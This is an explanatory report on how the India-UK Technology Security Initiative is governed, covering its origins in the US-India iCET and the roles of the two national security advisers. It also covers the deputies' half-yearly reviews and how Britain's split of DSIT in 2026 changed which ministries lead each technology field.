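# Governance and structure of the India-UK Technology Security Initiative

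## What is the Technology Security Initiative, and what structure did its founders give it?

The Technology Security Initiative (TSI) is an arrangement between the governments of India and the United Kingdom to cooperate in seven fields of advanced technology. David Lammy, then British Foreign Secretary, announced it in New Delhi on 24 July 2024. The two countries' National Security Advisers (NSAs) coordinate the initiative, and government departments on each side do the work. The UK government published the initiative's terms the day after the announcement in a short policy paper, the *UK-India Technology Security Initiative factsheet* (2024).

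The TSI belongs to a wider relationship. In May 2021 Narendra Modi and Boris Johnson, then the two prime ministers, agreed a "Comprehensive Strategic Partnership" and a ten-year plan for it, the Roadmap 2030, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs' *India-UK Bilateral Brief*. The TSI builds on that plan and narrows the focus to technologies that both governments regard as important for security as well as for growth. The seven fields, with the main work planned in each, are:

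- telecoms: joint research on 6G and on Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from different suppliers' interchangeable parts
- critical minerals: an observatory to share data on supply chains, with work on recycling and geological mapping
- semiconductors: chip design, packaging, skills and more resilient supply
- artificial intelligence: exchanges on governance, joint work on detecting bias, and groundwork for a Centre for Responsible AI
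- quantum technology: a high-level dialogue on the two national strategies, plus hackathons and training
- biotechnology and health technology: a partnership on engineering biology that takes in genomics, biomanufacturing and low-cost diagnostics
- advanced materials: graphene and other atomically thin materials, alloys and powders

The plans are more detailed for some fields than for others. Telecoms has eight commitments, including a research programme due to start in 2024, while in the quantum entry the governments begin by acknowledging that the subject is "an important area for discussion". They wrote that they would cooperate "across – but not limited to" these fields, so they could add another without amending anything.

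### The two National Security Advisers

An NSA advises a prime minister on national security and tries to get the relevant departments to follow one plan. David Cameron created the British post in 2010, together with the National Security Council, a cabinet committee. The Institute for Government's *National security adviser* describes the holder as the central coordinator on security, intelligence, defence and some foreign policy, working from the Cabinet Office. The National Security Secretariat, a permanent staff in the Cabinet Office, supports the NSA and coordinates security matters across government, according to the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Intelligence* page.

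Sir Tim Barrow was Britain's national security adviser (NSA) while the two sides were preparing the TSI. His successor, Jonathan Powell, appointed in November 2024, is the first NSA to serve as a special adviser, a political appointee rather than a permanent civil servant. The Institute for Government notes that the deputy NSAs therefore have to report to the cabinet secretary, the most senior civil servant. Under the TSI's design, the NSAs set direction and their deputies regularly review progress, but the British deputies now have a different manager from the one the founders would have had in mind.

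India's post dates from 1998–99, when the Vajpayee government set up a National Security Council after the 1998 nuclear tests. The Indian NSA has a larger job than the British one. Nainar's *The Evolution and Roles of India's National Security Council* describes the holder as the prime minister's principal adviser on national security, who also settles differences between agencies, oversees how they carry out decisions in a crisis and manages the nuclear deterrent. Ajit Doval, a former intelligence officer, represented India throughout the TSI's preparation. His staff, the National Security Council Secretariat, consists largely of civil servants and diplomats on loan. It writes policy papers and increasingly deals with foreign governments directly.

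Neither adviser runs a ministry. Their influence comes from access to the prime minister and the power to call officials together, but it is limited. Nainar cites the view of Arvind Gupta, a former Indian deputy NSA, that India's council is not yet "indispensable to government functioning".

### Origin in the US-India initiative

India had first tried a similar arrangement with the United States. President Joe Biden and Modi announced the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in May 2022, and Doval and his American counterpart, Jake Sullivan, led its first meeting in Washington on 31 January 2023. The White House's *United States and India Elevate Strategic Partnership* (2023) lists officials from a wide range of agencies at the meeting, including the head of NASA, the director of the National Science Foundation, and India's space agency chairman, top telecoms official and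 principal scientific adviser. The governments also promised a standing mechanism to address regulatory barriers and gave the two National Security Councils the job of coordinating the ministries before the next meeting.

In *What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?*, Rudra Chaudhuri (2023), then director of the think tank Carnegie India, responded to journalists who had asked what the deal was. He counted eight to ten streams of work rather than a single deal, each with its own agreements still to be negotiated. One stream involved export licences for Indian space startups, and another involved American investment in Indian chipmaking.

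Doval stopped in London on his way home in early February 2023 and met Barrow at the Cabinet Office. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, joined them briefly, which the Indian High Commission called a "special gesture". The Week's contemporary report, *British PM Rishi Sunak joins UK-India NSA meeting* (2023), mentions trade, defence, science and technology but no plan to copy iCET. *The India-United Kingdom Technology and Security Initiative* (Chaudhuri, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) says the British side told the Indian team it found the iCET structure attractive. This is the only account of that exchange, but Chaudhuri and colleagues spoke to officials in both capitals, and the similarity between the two designs supports their account.

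Doval and Barrow met again in New Delhi in May 2024 for what NDTV identified as the India-UK Strategic Dialogue, the two NSAs' annual meeting on security as a whole. According to Eastern Eye's *NSA Barrow holds talks with Indian counterpart Doval*, the Indian foreign ministry's spokesman said the talks this time "centred around" the planned initiative, which he called a future "major bilateral mechanism".

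Both countries held general elections that year. ABC News' *India and UK launch tech initiative* reports that free trade negotiators suspended their talks for the campaigns after 13 rounds without a breakthrough. The NSAs' project continued through the campaigns and a change of government in London. Labour won power on 4 July, and Lammy announced the TSI less than three weeks later. The UK government's press release, *Foreign Secretary meets Indian Prime Minister Modi*, credits the two NSAs with having "spearheaded and agreed" the text, which Lammy delivered on the prime minister's behalf.

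### What the founders copied, and why

Leadership by the NSAs is the most obvious borrowing from iCET, but the half-yearly review by their deputies also has a precedent there. In December 2023 the American and Indian deputies, Jon Finer and Vikram Misri, held what the White House's *Readout of Principal Deputy National Security Advisor Jon Finer's Travel to India* (2023) calls an "intersessional review" of iCET. The NSAs were supposed to meet again before the end of that year but did not do so until 17 June 2024, the date given in the White House's *The United States and India Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024). The TSI's founders required the deputies to review progress twice a year, so that these checks would not depend on the two busy NSAs finding a date to meet.

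The TSI's mechanism for trade and licensing also resembles one that grew out of iCET. India's Foreign Secretary and two American under secretaries had opened a Strategic Trade Dialogue in June 2023. The Embassy of India's *Launch of India-US Strategic Trade Dialogue* describes it as a key mechanism for advancing iCET's technology and trade plans.

The TSI did not copy all of the American design. A week after the launch, Nachiappan and Tanwar noted in *Exploring New Frontiers* that it had no clear counterpart to iCET's work on jointly producing defence equipment, but gave more attention to technical standards and internet governance. They saw the same unstated motives behind both initiatives, which were to limit the growth of China's technology industry and to insure against a crisis over Taiwan that would cut off the supply of chips.

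The case for putting NSAs in charge is that responsibility for technology is divided among ministries. For example, the planned semiconductor work covers raw materials, chips for telecoms networks, hardware security and trade missions. In India, mines, telecoms and electronics each have their own ministry or department. A British company that wants to share a sensitive design may need a licence from the Export Control Joint Unit, which controls British exports of military and dual-use items. None of these bodies can instruct the others, but an NSA can convene them and take a dispute to the prime minister. Chaudhuri called the security council staffs "administrative guides" for this reason. He argued that they convene but do not own the initiative, and that line ministries still have to change the rules. Chaudhuri and colleagues later made the same case for the TSI, writing that because the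 NSAs monitor it, there is "a possibility to minimize domestic administrative frictions", but they reported no instance of this happening.

They also thought the British version lacked drive. In May 2025, after a closed discussion with sixty officials, scientists, investors and others, they wrote that they had "not yet detected" a clear strategic rationale for the TSI and that it seemed to run at the administrative level. iCET had the attention of both leaders, and Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024) report that it had a clear strategic directive from the White House. The criticism matters because the TSI borrowed iCET's design, and an NSA's influence over ministries depends on the prime minister's interest in the subject. The United States and India had already replaced iCET with an initiative called TRUST in February 2025.

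### The design in the founding factsheet

At the top of the TSI, the two NSAs set the priority areas and identify what the governments call "interdependencies", the points where one field relies on another, as chipmaking relies on minerals. They are to do this "through existing and new dialogues", but the text does not specify how often they must meet about the TSI.

The two countries' deputy national security advisers review progress every six months. This is the only recurring duty for which the founding factsheet sets a timetable. The governments did not set measures of progress or promise to publish the reviews' findings.

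Below the NSAs and their deputies, each of the seven fields has a lead ministry on each side, which makes the TSI more specific on this point than iCET was at its launch. Britain's lead in six of the seven was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which has since been abolished. Much of the structure already existed. The ministries were to widen the mandate of the Strategic Tech Dialogue, an older technology policy forum, for telecoms, semiconductors and AI, and to expand an existing dialogue on science and innovation for quantum. Advanced materials got a new high-level dialogue. The governments also planned talks on global technology governance, to coordinate their positions on digital standards and promote web addresses in non-Latin scripts.

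India's Ministry of External Affairs (MEA) and "the UK government", with no department specified, were to lead a mechanism to promote trade in these technologies and resolve licensing and regulatory problems. The mechanism is separate from the seven fields because export licensing can delay work in any of them.

The last element is a channel through which industry and academia would "help shape the TSI". It has no named lead, membership or starting date. In the meantime, the trade association techUK said in *The UK and India sign a new Technology Security Initiative* (2024) that it would monitor the sub-initiatives, discuss them at its own UK-India forum and write a white paper on putting some of them into practice.

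### Legal status, money and duration

The TSI is a political commitment and almost certainly does not bind either country in law. No official text states this outright, so the conclusion rests on the founding factsheet's form and wording. A treaty would normally have clauses on entry into force, disputes and withdrawal, and the factsheet has none. It is a policy paper in which the governments describe the TSI as "a platform and a strong signal of intent", and it mostly uses verbs such as "explore", "encourage" and "facilitate". techUK wrote that the prime ministers "signed" the initiative. The official wording is that they were "launching" it, although the British press release also uses the word "agreement".

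The list of documents from Modi's July 2025 visit to London also suggests that the TSI is not a treaty. PMIndia's *PM meets PM of the United Kingdom* lists five documents that the two sides signed or adopted, including the free trade agreement, which has 26 chapters. The TSI is a separate entry, listed as a "Statement". Either government could therefore let the initiative lapse without breaking a legal obligation, and ministers can change it without going back to a parliament.

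The TSI has no budget of its own. Its projects are funded individually by bodies that would be funding research anyway, so it is hard to tell what the TSI has added. At the launch, British and Indian funders announced £7 million for telecoms research, which the UK government placed under the two countries' existing science partnership. The Tribune's *India, UK mark one year of Tech Security Initiative* (2025) reported that a year later the governments counted a £7 million telecoms programme among the TSI's milestones. The largest sum tied to a single TSI project so far came in October 2025, for a telecoms research centre. It is a combined £24 million over four years, according to the UK government's *India-UK Connectivity and Innovation Centre* (2025).

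The founders created no secretariat. The NSAs' existing staffs presumably prepare meetings and follow up with departments, as NSA staffs did under iCET. The founders also set no end date and no point at which the two governments must decide whether to continue.

### What Vision 2035 changed

On 24 July 2025, exactly a year after the launch, Modi and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, endorsed a new statement of aims for the whole relationship. The UK government's *India-UK Vision 2035* (2025) presents cooperation on technology as "building on" the TSI, in effect renewing its mandate. It keeps all seven fields but now puts telecoms, AI and critical minerals first. Work on these three is meant to prepare for "future collaboration" on semiconductors, quantum, biotechnology and advanced materials.

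The full text on PMIndia, the Indian prime minister's website, adds cyber security to the TSI's subjects. It also gives each of the three leading fields a new body: a joint centre for AI, the telecoms centre that later received the £24 million, and an industry guild for critical minerals. The governments promised regular "Strategic Export & Technology Cooperation Dialogues" on licensing and export controls, covering defence and aerospace among other sectors. This brought in some of the defence trade that the TSI had left out. Chaudhuri and colleagues had recommended something similar two months earlier, when they urged the two countries to copy iCET's trade dialogue and treat export controls as central.

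Vision 2035 made a larger change by giving elected politicians a formal role in supervising work that the founders had left to the two NSAs and their deputies. The prime ministers give strategic direction, and India's External Affairs Minister and the British Foreign Secretary review implementation every year. The text does not mention the NSAs, and it neither repeats nor cancels their deputies' half-yearly review. The governments did not say how the two reviews should fit together.

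## Who directs the initiative, and have the promised reviews taken place?

The Indian and British National Security Advisers still direct the Technology Security Initiative. Their deputies are meant to review it every six months and should have held four reviews by December 2026, but only the first, in London in January 2025, is on public record. The advisers reviewed the initiative in New Delhi in April 2026, during talks that also covered terrorism, defence and two wars.

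### What the NSAs and their deputies decide

The NSAs set the TSI's priorities, their deputies check progress, and ministries run the projects. The governments have not published a procedure for dealing with a stalled project. Presumably a deputy would raise it with the NSA, who could press the responsible minister.

The natural place for the NSAs to discuss the TSI is their annual Strategic Dialogue, but its agenda is much wider, so technology has to share the time with the two governments' other current concerns. When Sir Tim Barrow, then the British NSA, spent two days in India in May 2024, the talks covered security, technology and regional affairs, India TV (2024) reported.

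The biggest change of priorities so far was made above the level of the NSAs, when Modi and Starmer endorsed Vision 2035, which put telecoms, AI and critical minerals ahead of the other four fields. The NSAs' staffs may well have drafted that ranking.

### Who holds the posts

Ajit Doval has been India's NSA since 2014, so he has represented India at every stage of the TSI. Britain's side has been less settled. Barrow, NSA since 2022, prepared the initiative with Doval. In August 2024, a month after the launch, Starmer cancelled the appointment of General Gwyn Jenkins as Barrow's successor. Britain then had no named successor for three months. In November, Starmer surprised Whitehall by recruiting Jonathan Powell, according to the British Foreign Policy Group's *Effective parliamentary scrutiny of foreign defence and security policy*.

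The UK Government's biography, *Jonathan Powell*, lists 15 years as a diplomat, 12 as Tony Blair's chief of staff, and work on peace talks in Northern Ireland, the Basque Country and Colombia. Earlier national security advisers served as secretary to the National Security Council and led its staff, but the Institute for Government notes that this changed with Powell, who attends the council but is not a formal member.

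The Jewish Chronicle's *Burnham backs national security adviser amid row over wife's Palestine Action post* (2026) shows that Powell was still in post on 21 October 2026 under Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham. The latest dated evidence that Doval was in post is from April 2026. Neither government appears to have announced a replacement since, so both men very probably still held their posts at the start of December.

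The deputies are harder to identify because no published account names the officials who met in London in January 2025. Britain has more than one deputy NSA. Matthew Collins gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in that role in July 2025, according to a UK Parliament transcript, and again six months later, according to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2026). No public source connects him with the TSI's reviews.

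### The first review and the missing summer meeting

The deputies held their first review on schedule, six months after the launch. techUK's *UK-India Tech and Security Initiative Roundtable* gave the dates as 30–31 January 2025 and called the meeting the "first half-yearly review". The trade association published this notice in advance to attract companies to a discussion of telecoms and semiconductors on the first day, which it was organising with the Confederation of Indian Industry. The notice described the two bodies as the TSI's "joint industry delivery partners".

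Two accounts written after the advance notice show that the deputies' meeting went ahead. Three weeks after it, Barad (2025) wrote in *UK-India Technology Security Initiative* that the deputies had recently met in London to assess developments. In May, Chaudhuri and colleagues also wrote that the first deputy-level meetings took place in London at the end of January. Neither account records what the deputies found or decided.

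Chaudhuri and colleagues also expected the NSAs to hold their own review that summer, but no public account shows that they did. The heads of the two foreign ministries, Vikram Misri and Oliver Robbins, did hold the first Strategic Exports and Technology Cooperation Dialogue in New Delhi on 3 June 2025, according to The Tribune's *India, UK hold 17th UK-India Foreign Office Consultations*. Misri had taken part in the 2023 review of iCET as India's deputy NSA, but by 2025 he was Foreign Secretary, so his meeting with Robbins was not a deputy-level review.

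In July the governments marked the TSI's first anniversary with a statement about its achievements. Modi and Starmer then welcomed "tangible progress" in telecoms, critical minerals, AI and health technology in the UK Government's *India-UK joint statement* (2025) of 9 October. These texts are a poor substitute for a review because such statements list successes that both sides are happy to publish, and a useful review would also cover whatever had stalled. The NSAs may have reviewed the initiative privately while preparing for Modi's July visit to London, but there is no public evidence either way.

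### The Delhi meeting of April 2026

The only NSA-level review of the TSI on public record took place on 23 April 2026, 21 months after the launch, when Doval hosted Powell for the annual Strategic Dialogue. ThePrint's *India-UK discuss tech, terror & security as both NSAs meet* (2026) highlights terrorism and extremism, including Indian concerns about "pro-Khalistan elements" in Britain, meaning supporters of a separate Sikh state. The NSAs also discussed joint production of defence equipment, maritime security in the Indo-Pacific, the war in Ukraine, and the fighting in West Asia, which was threatening trade routes.

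The two sides noted TSI results in telecoms, critical minerals and AI, the three fields that Vision 2035 puts first. NDTV's *Tech, Terror And Defence* adds that they highlighted the establishment of India's first commercial compound semiconductor plant, in Bhubaneswar, Odisha. Compound semiconductors combine two or more elements, and some handle high voltages better than silicon. The British company Clas-SiC Wafer Fab is working on the plant with an Indian firm, SiCSem. Neither outlet explains what the TSI contributed to the project, so the plant is weak evidence that the initiative is working.

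The NSAs then agreed to expand cooperation in semiconductors, quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced materials, the four fields that Vision 2035 had left for later. In doing so, they followed the prime ministers' order of work. They also agreed to strengthen institutional links on cyber security, which Vision 2035 had added to the TSI's subjects.

The British account is shorter and puts more emphasis on business. Five days after the meeting, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister for science and technology, told MPs that Powell had led discussions on the TSI in Delhi, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative* (2026). Narayan did not mention the four fields, but said the two sides had agreed that "the next phase of the TSI must prioritise business engagement and growth". The Indian reports do not mention this new priority.

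The two accounts are compatible. Narayan had good reason to emphasise growth because he was replying to a debate about the TSI in which MPs wanted to know what it would do for their constituencies. Indian officials highlighted a factory in India, and Doval encouraged British manufacturers to work with India's defence industry. The difference in emphasis could still matter later. A British firm that helps build a plant in Odisha serves India's aim of making more chips at home, but the benefit to British growth depends on what the firm earns from it. The NSAs have not published a target, budget or deadline against which both governments could judge such a project.

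### Four reviews due, one on record

Counting in half-years from July 2024, the deputies' reviews fell due around the dates below. The next would be due in January 2027.

| Review due | Deputy-level review on record | Other relevant meetings and statements |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | London, 30–31 January 2025 | Industry roundtable, 30 January |
| July 2025 | None found | Foreign ministry talks, 3 June; anniversary statement, 24 July; prime ministers' statement, 9 October |
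| January 2026 | None found | NSAs' Strategic Dialogue, 23 April |
| July 2026 | None found | Foreign ministers' review of Vision 2035, 4 June |

One of the four reviews is confirmed to have taken place. A generous reader could count two by accepting the NSAs' April 2026 meeting in place of the review due that January. But that meeting came three months late, and the founders wanted the deputies' reviews in addition to the NSAs' own talks.

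The gaps do not prove that the deputies missed three meetings, because official briefs have also omitted a meeting that did take place. A July 2025 brief on relations with Britain from India's Ministry of External Affairs lists the Indian Speaker's visit to London on 7–9 January 2025 and a financial dialogue there that April, but not the deputies' review in London on 30–31 January. It does not mention the TSI at all. *Political Relations*, a later brief from the High Commission of India, London, updated in 2026, describes the TSI and mentions the anniversary statement but no review at any level.

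A meeting's public summary can omit a review. The NSAs discussed the TSI at their Delhi talks in April 2026, but the Indian foreign ministry's spokesman left it out of the short summary he posted afterwards. His post, which News On AIR's *NSA Ajit Doval meets his counterpart from UK, Jonathan Powell* (2026) relayed, mentioned defence, security and global challenges.

Three gaps in a row are still suspicious. The first review came with an industry event, and analysts had mentioned it in two articles by May. If the deputies had repeated that format, somebody would probably have advertised it. They may instead have met by video or during another visit. The reviews may also have lapsed after July 2025, when Vision 2035 gave the two foreign ministers their own annual review. S. Jaishankar and Yvette Cooper reviewed progress under Vision 2035 on 4 June 2026, according to *EAM Jaishankar, UK Foreign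 Secy Cooper launch initiatives on critical minerals, education* (Jacob, 2026). Officials could reasonably have decided that a second set of reviews was unnecessary, although neither government has announced such a decision.

The initiative has not lapsed. The Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (3 December 2026) describes Britain's technology partnership with India as "centred around" the TSI. It announces four trials of British AI tools at Indian companies but does not mention a review.

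### What NSA leadership gains and what it risks

The main benefit of having national security advisers direct the initiative is their access across government. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) recorded that Powell, the British adviser, also met Jaishankar on the day of the April 2026 dialogue. *Defence Secretary Rajesh Kumar Singh meets National Security Adviser of UK* (News On AIR, 2026) reports that Powell discussed defence cooperation with the top civil servant at India's defence ministry the same day. A British official responsible only for telecoms or AI would be unlikely to get all three meetings in a day.

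This reach could be useful in export licensing. British academics told Chaudhuri and colleagues that export controls made joint research with Indian universities "extremely onerous". Universities often cannot tell the licensing authority what a product is and who will use it, as companies usually can, because their researchers are still developing the technology and do not yet know its uses. Britain exempts work at the two earliest stages of development, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found even that boundary fairly subjective. An NSA could ask science officials and licensing staff to agree on a workable rule, but there is still no public example of either NSA doing so under the TSI.

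The most obvious drawback of putting the NSAs in charge is their crowded agenda. Wars and terrorist threats are urgent, while a delay to a quantum research programme rarely is. The deputies' reviews should protect the TSI from this problem, since they require somebody to look at it regularly whatever else is happening. The lack of evidence that three of these reviews took place is therefore more worrying than a gap between the NSAs' own meetings.

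NSA leadership also makes the initiative dependent on a few people. In October 2026, the Conservatives asked whether Burnham had confidence in Powell after Powell's wife posted on social media about a banned group, although the police took no action. Burnham's spokesman praised Powell, but when journalists asked directly about confidence, he replied that he had already answered. Powell kept his job, but the episode shows how the TSI could lose its British head over a controversy unrelated to India or technology. The effect of a change on the Indian side is still untested, because Doval has led that side since the initiative began.

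Secrecy makes both problems harder to spot. Every British NSA before Powell had given evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of MPs and peers. Dunton (2025), in *Tussle over watchdog panel's access to national security adviser*, reports that in March 2025 the government refused to let Powell appear in public because he was a special adviser. Ministers later agreed that he would answer the committee's questions, according to The Independent's *National security adviser will face MPs, minister confirms*. By July 2025 the committee had not heard from an NSA for two and a half years, which included most of the TSI's preparation and its whole first year.

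In March 2026 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy complained that unclear departmental responsibilities made national security policy hard to scrutinise. It does not object to giving NSAs a supervisory role, and recommended regular progress reports to the NSA and his deputies, but it also wanted those reports passed on to its own members. The government replied that departments already reported periodically under an internal system, and offered to brief the committee, in private where appropriate. The exchange concerned Britain's National Security Strategy, but the TSI is also hard to scrutinise because its reviews are unpublished.

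India and the UK could disclose some information about the reviews without revealing sensitive discussions. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet* (2024), the American and Indian governments disclosed that their deputies had reviewed iCET in 2023 to support efforts to remove barriers to technology trade. India has therefore already accepted this level of disclosure with another partner. Publishing a similar sentence after each TSI review would show whether the deputies were keeping to their timetable.

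## Which ministries run the work, and what changed when Britain abolished DSIT?

Five Indian ministries and departments lead work in the Technology Security Initiative's seven fields. Britain started with three lead departments, because DSIT led in six of the fields. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished DSIT and divided its work among the Cabinet Office, the culture department and an enlarged business department. In most fields India's lead ministry still has a single British counterpart under a new name, but in AI it now has at least two.

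### Who leads in each field

The founding factsheet still lists DSIT, so the last column below is based on the domestic responsibilities that British ministers received in July 2026. MeitY is India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. DCMS is Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and DBIST is its Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which officials now often shorten to BIST.

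| Field | Indian lead | British lead in 2024 | Dialogue that carries the work | British lead now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Department of Telecommunications | DSIT | Strategic Tech Dialogue (telecoms pillar) | DCMS |
| Critical minerals | Ministry of Mines | Foreign Office and energy department | None specified | Unconfirmed; both departments still exist |
| Semiconductors | MeitY | DSIT | Strategic Tech Dialogue | DBIST |
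| Artificial intelligence | MeitY | DSIT | Strategic Tech Dialogue | Cabinet Office and DBIST |
| Quantum | Department of Science and Technology | DSIT | Science and innovation dialogue | DBIST |
| Biotechnology and health technology | Department of Biotechnology | DSIT | None specified; a new partnership on engineering biology | DBIST |
| Advanced materials | Department of Science and Technology | DSIT | A new high-level dialogue | Probably DBIST |

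Responsibility for critical minerals is the least certain. The Cabinet Office's account of the reorganisation, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), does not mention them. The Foreign Office was still involved shortly beforehand. Deccan Chronicle's *India, UK Unveil New Initiatives on Critical Minerals, Maritime Security* (2026) reports that Yvette Cooper, then Foreign Secretary, discussed new opportunities in critical minerals with S. Jaishankar on 4 June.

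Chris McDonald, the science minister at DBIST, took over quantum and engineering biology. His official brief, the UK government's *Minister of State (Minister for Science, Innovation and Investment)*, also includes life sciences and "international tech". He is also a health minister, which may help in biotechnology. The initiative's founders wanted India's Department of Biotechnology to work with Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research on technology for women's health. His brief does not mention advanced materials, but he is responsible for research and the main public research funder, so he very probably covers that field too.

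### Dialogues instead of working groups

The founders of the TSI gave most of the work to dialogues, which are periodic meetings between officials from the lead ministries, and reused existing ones where they could. They did not create any standing body called a working group. The Strategic Tech Dialogue, which already had a telecoms pillar, has the largest share of the work, with three of the seven fields and the planned talks on global technology governance.

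In quantum, officials are supposed to study each other's national strategies before choosing joint research. The work on advanced materials also includes qualification and certification, the tests that a new alloy or composite must pass before manufacturers can use it. Critical minerals has no dialogue of its own, but the founders planned a roadmap and a "community" of academics, innovators and companies instead.

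Because the initiative used existing dialogues, officials could start without negotiating terms for new bodies. However, the founders did not specify how often any of the dialogues should meet, who should attend or what they should produce, so a ministry that lost interest in its field could let the meetings lapse without missing a deadline. The accounts of the ministerial contacts described below do not present any of them as a session of the Strategic Tech Dialogue.

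Some of the newer groups come from industry. In June 2026 Nasscom, the trade association for India's IT companies, set up a UK Technology Advisory Council to advise the Indian High Commission in London, according to IANS's *Nasscom forms Technology Advisory Council to boost India-UK tech partnership* (2026). The council gives companies a regular way to put their views to Indian diplomats, but it is narrower than the channel for industry and academia that the founders promised. The industry guild for critical minerals that the prime ministers promised in Vision 2035 is closer to a sector group, although it is also for companies rather than ministries.

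Ministers have also met about individual fields. Before DSIT closed, India's junior communications minister and DSIT's minister for AI and online safety held telecoms talks that they linked to the TSI. They discussed satellite connections, quantum communications, and the use of AI to manage mobile networks and combat phone scams. India also asked Britain to support its bids for the post of radio director at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, and to host the agency's 2030 conference.

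The two ministers reviewed progress under a memorandum between India's telecoms department and DCMS, even though DSIT was then responsible for British telecoms policy. The memorandum presumably dates from before 2023, when that responsibility moved from DCMS to DSIT. If so, it has already remained in use through one British reorganisation, which is an encouraging precedent for the agreements DSIT left behind.

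### The trade and licensing mechanism

India's foreign ministry, the MEA, leads the mechanism on trade and licensing, which the founders placed outside the seven fields. This is a reasonable choice because the ministries that promote chips or telecoms do not usually decide what may be exported.

The best candidate for this mechanism is the Strategic Exports and Technology Cooperation Dialogue, which Misri and Robbins first held in June 2025 as part of the two foreign ministries' annual consultations. It was meant to build "mutual understanding of systems" and agree areas for future cooperation in sectors such as technology and defence, according to the UK government's *UK and India hold high level dialogue in Delhi*.

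The dialogue is probably the promised mechanism, although the British announcement does not say so or mention the TSI. The MEA leads it for India, as the founders intended, and its subjects overlap heavily with the TSI's. Seven weeks later the prime ministers promised regular dialogues of almost the same name in Vision 2035, the document that renewed the TSI. The main difference is that the dialogue also covers defence.

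Even if the dialogue is the promised mechanism, its first session was preparatory. Officials can settle cases more easily if they understand each other's licensing systems, but the announcement does not mention any settlements. It is unclear whether the dialogue has met again. The foreign ministries' consultations are annual, so if officials had kept to the same format, a second session would have been due around June 2026.

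### What Britain changed in July 2026

Rishi Sunak created DSIT in 2023 to bring science, digital policy and new technologies into one department. Burnham broke it up within days of taking office. The Cabinet Office said on 22 July that it would take over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the state body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Telecoms and online safety went to DCMS, and science and innovation went to the Department for Business and Trade, which became DBIST.

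That announcement did not assign semiconductors, quantum or biotechnology to a department. They later appeared in the briefs of two DBIST ministers, McDonald and AI minister Kanishka Narayan. Four of the six fields that DSIT led have therefore probably stayed together, and India's two science departments still have one British counterpart each.

On 18 June P. Kumaran, India's High Commissioner in London, met Emran Mian, the top civil servant at DSIT, to discuss AI, emerging technologies and research, according to IANS's *India, UK discuss advancing collaborations in AI, emerging technologies* (2026). Five weeks later the government was dismantling DSIT. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the science minister, Lord Vallance, left their posts, and Ed Miliband replaced Cooper as Foreign Secretary, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026).

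The transfer was slow. On 6 August Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science and technology, was still asking ministers where DSIT's teams would go (Markson, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). On 17 August Mobile UK (2026), the trade association for the British mobile networks, welcomed Ian Murray of DCMS as telecoms minister. In September the government told Onwurah's committee that it had not settled where a few policy areas and corporate functions would go, but expected to place them by the end of the month (MLex, *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry*, 2026). It is unclear whether these included any TSI work.

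The change matters most for the Strategic Tech Dialogue. DSIT could prepare the British position on telecoms, semiconductors and AI by itself, and refer disagreements between its teams to one secretary of state. Those subjects now belong to three departments. For the earlier telecoms talks, which covered mobile networks, AI and fraud, DSIT sent a minister who could speak for the whole department even though his own brief did not include telecoms. Today Murray would have to cover the networks and Narayan the AI, or one of them would need the other's agreement beforehand. The National Security Advisers' coordination of the TSI has therefore become more important for Britain.

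The reorganisation could help with licensing. DBIST took over the Investment Security Unit, which screens investments in sensitive British companies, from the Cabinet Office. The Export Control Joint Unit was already part of the business department and presumably remains there. So one secretary of state probably now oversees both the research that Britain wants to share with India and many of the controls that can block it. Reform could sensibly start with the export rules that British academics find burdensome.

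### AI: from one counterpart to several

MeitY leads for India on both AI and semiconductors, and India's side did not change for AI when Britain abolished DSIT. Until July 2026, MeitY dealt with DSIT, where one junior minister was responsible for AI opportunities, the AI Security Institute and semiconductors, according to his old brief, the UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*. The two sides' responsibilities therefore matched closely.

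That minister was Narayan, and he kept most of this work when Burnham promoted him. He now serves in the Cabinet Office and DBIST at the same time. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* divides his responsibilities as follows:

- **Cabinet Office:** AI strategy, the AI Taskforce, the AI Security Institute and the use of AI in public services
- **DBIST:** AI policy, semiconductors, data infrastructure, computing power for researchers, and the use of AI across the economy

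The boundary between "AI strategy" and "AI policy" is not obvious, so a foreign official could easily approach the wrong department. Suppose MeitY wanted to work with Britain on testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) before banks adopt them. The AI Security Institute's expertise is in the Cabinet Office, while DBIST supports companies adopting the technology. If the project also dealt with online scams, MeitY might need to work with DCMS too.

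Narayan leads the new AI Taskforce, and Vallance, the former science minister, chairs it. The taskforce reports to Narayan and the cabinet secretary, but Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* warns that this could produce "overlapping centres of influence" unless the government clarifies who controls the budget, the officials and the final decisions.

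Narayan's double appointment keeps the split manageable for India because MeitY's minister can still raise both AI security and semiconductors with him. He also now attends Cabinet, which he did not do at DSIT. But his officials work in two departments under more senior ministers, Louise Haigh at the Cabinet Office and Jonathan Reynolds at DBIST. Dods Political Intelligence points out that those two, not Narayan, control departmental spending. He would therefore have to persuade at least one of them to fund any joint project with MeitY that needed new money.

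Powell leads the British side of the TSI from the Cabinet Office, so the move should also make it easier for his staff to involve AI officials in preparing for talks with India.

### Who has spoken for Britain since

The contacts since July fit the new division of work fairly well. On 12 October Reynolds and Amanda Brooks, DBIST's interim top civil servant, met Jitendra Singh, India's science minister, whose delegation included the head of the Department of Science and Technology. IANS's *India, UK explore cooperation in space, civil nuclear energy and emerging technologies* (2026) reports that they spent much of the meeting on satellites, space startups and small nuclear reactors, with AI, quantum technologies and cybersecurity also on the agenda.

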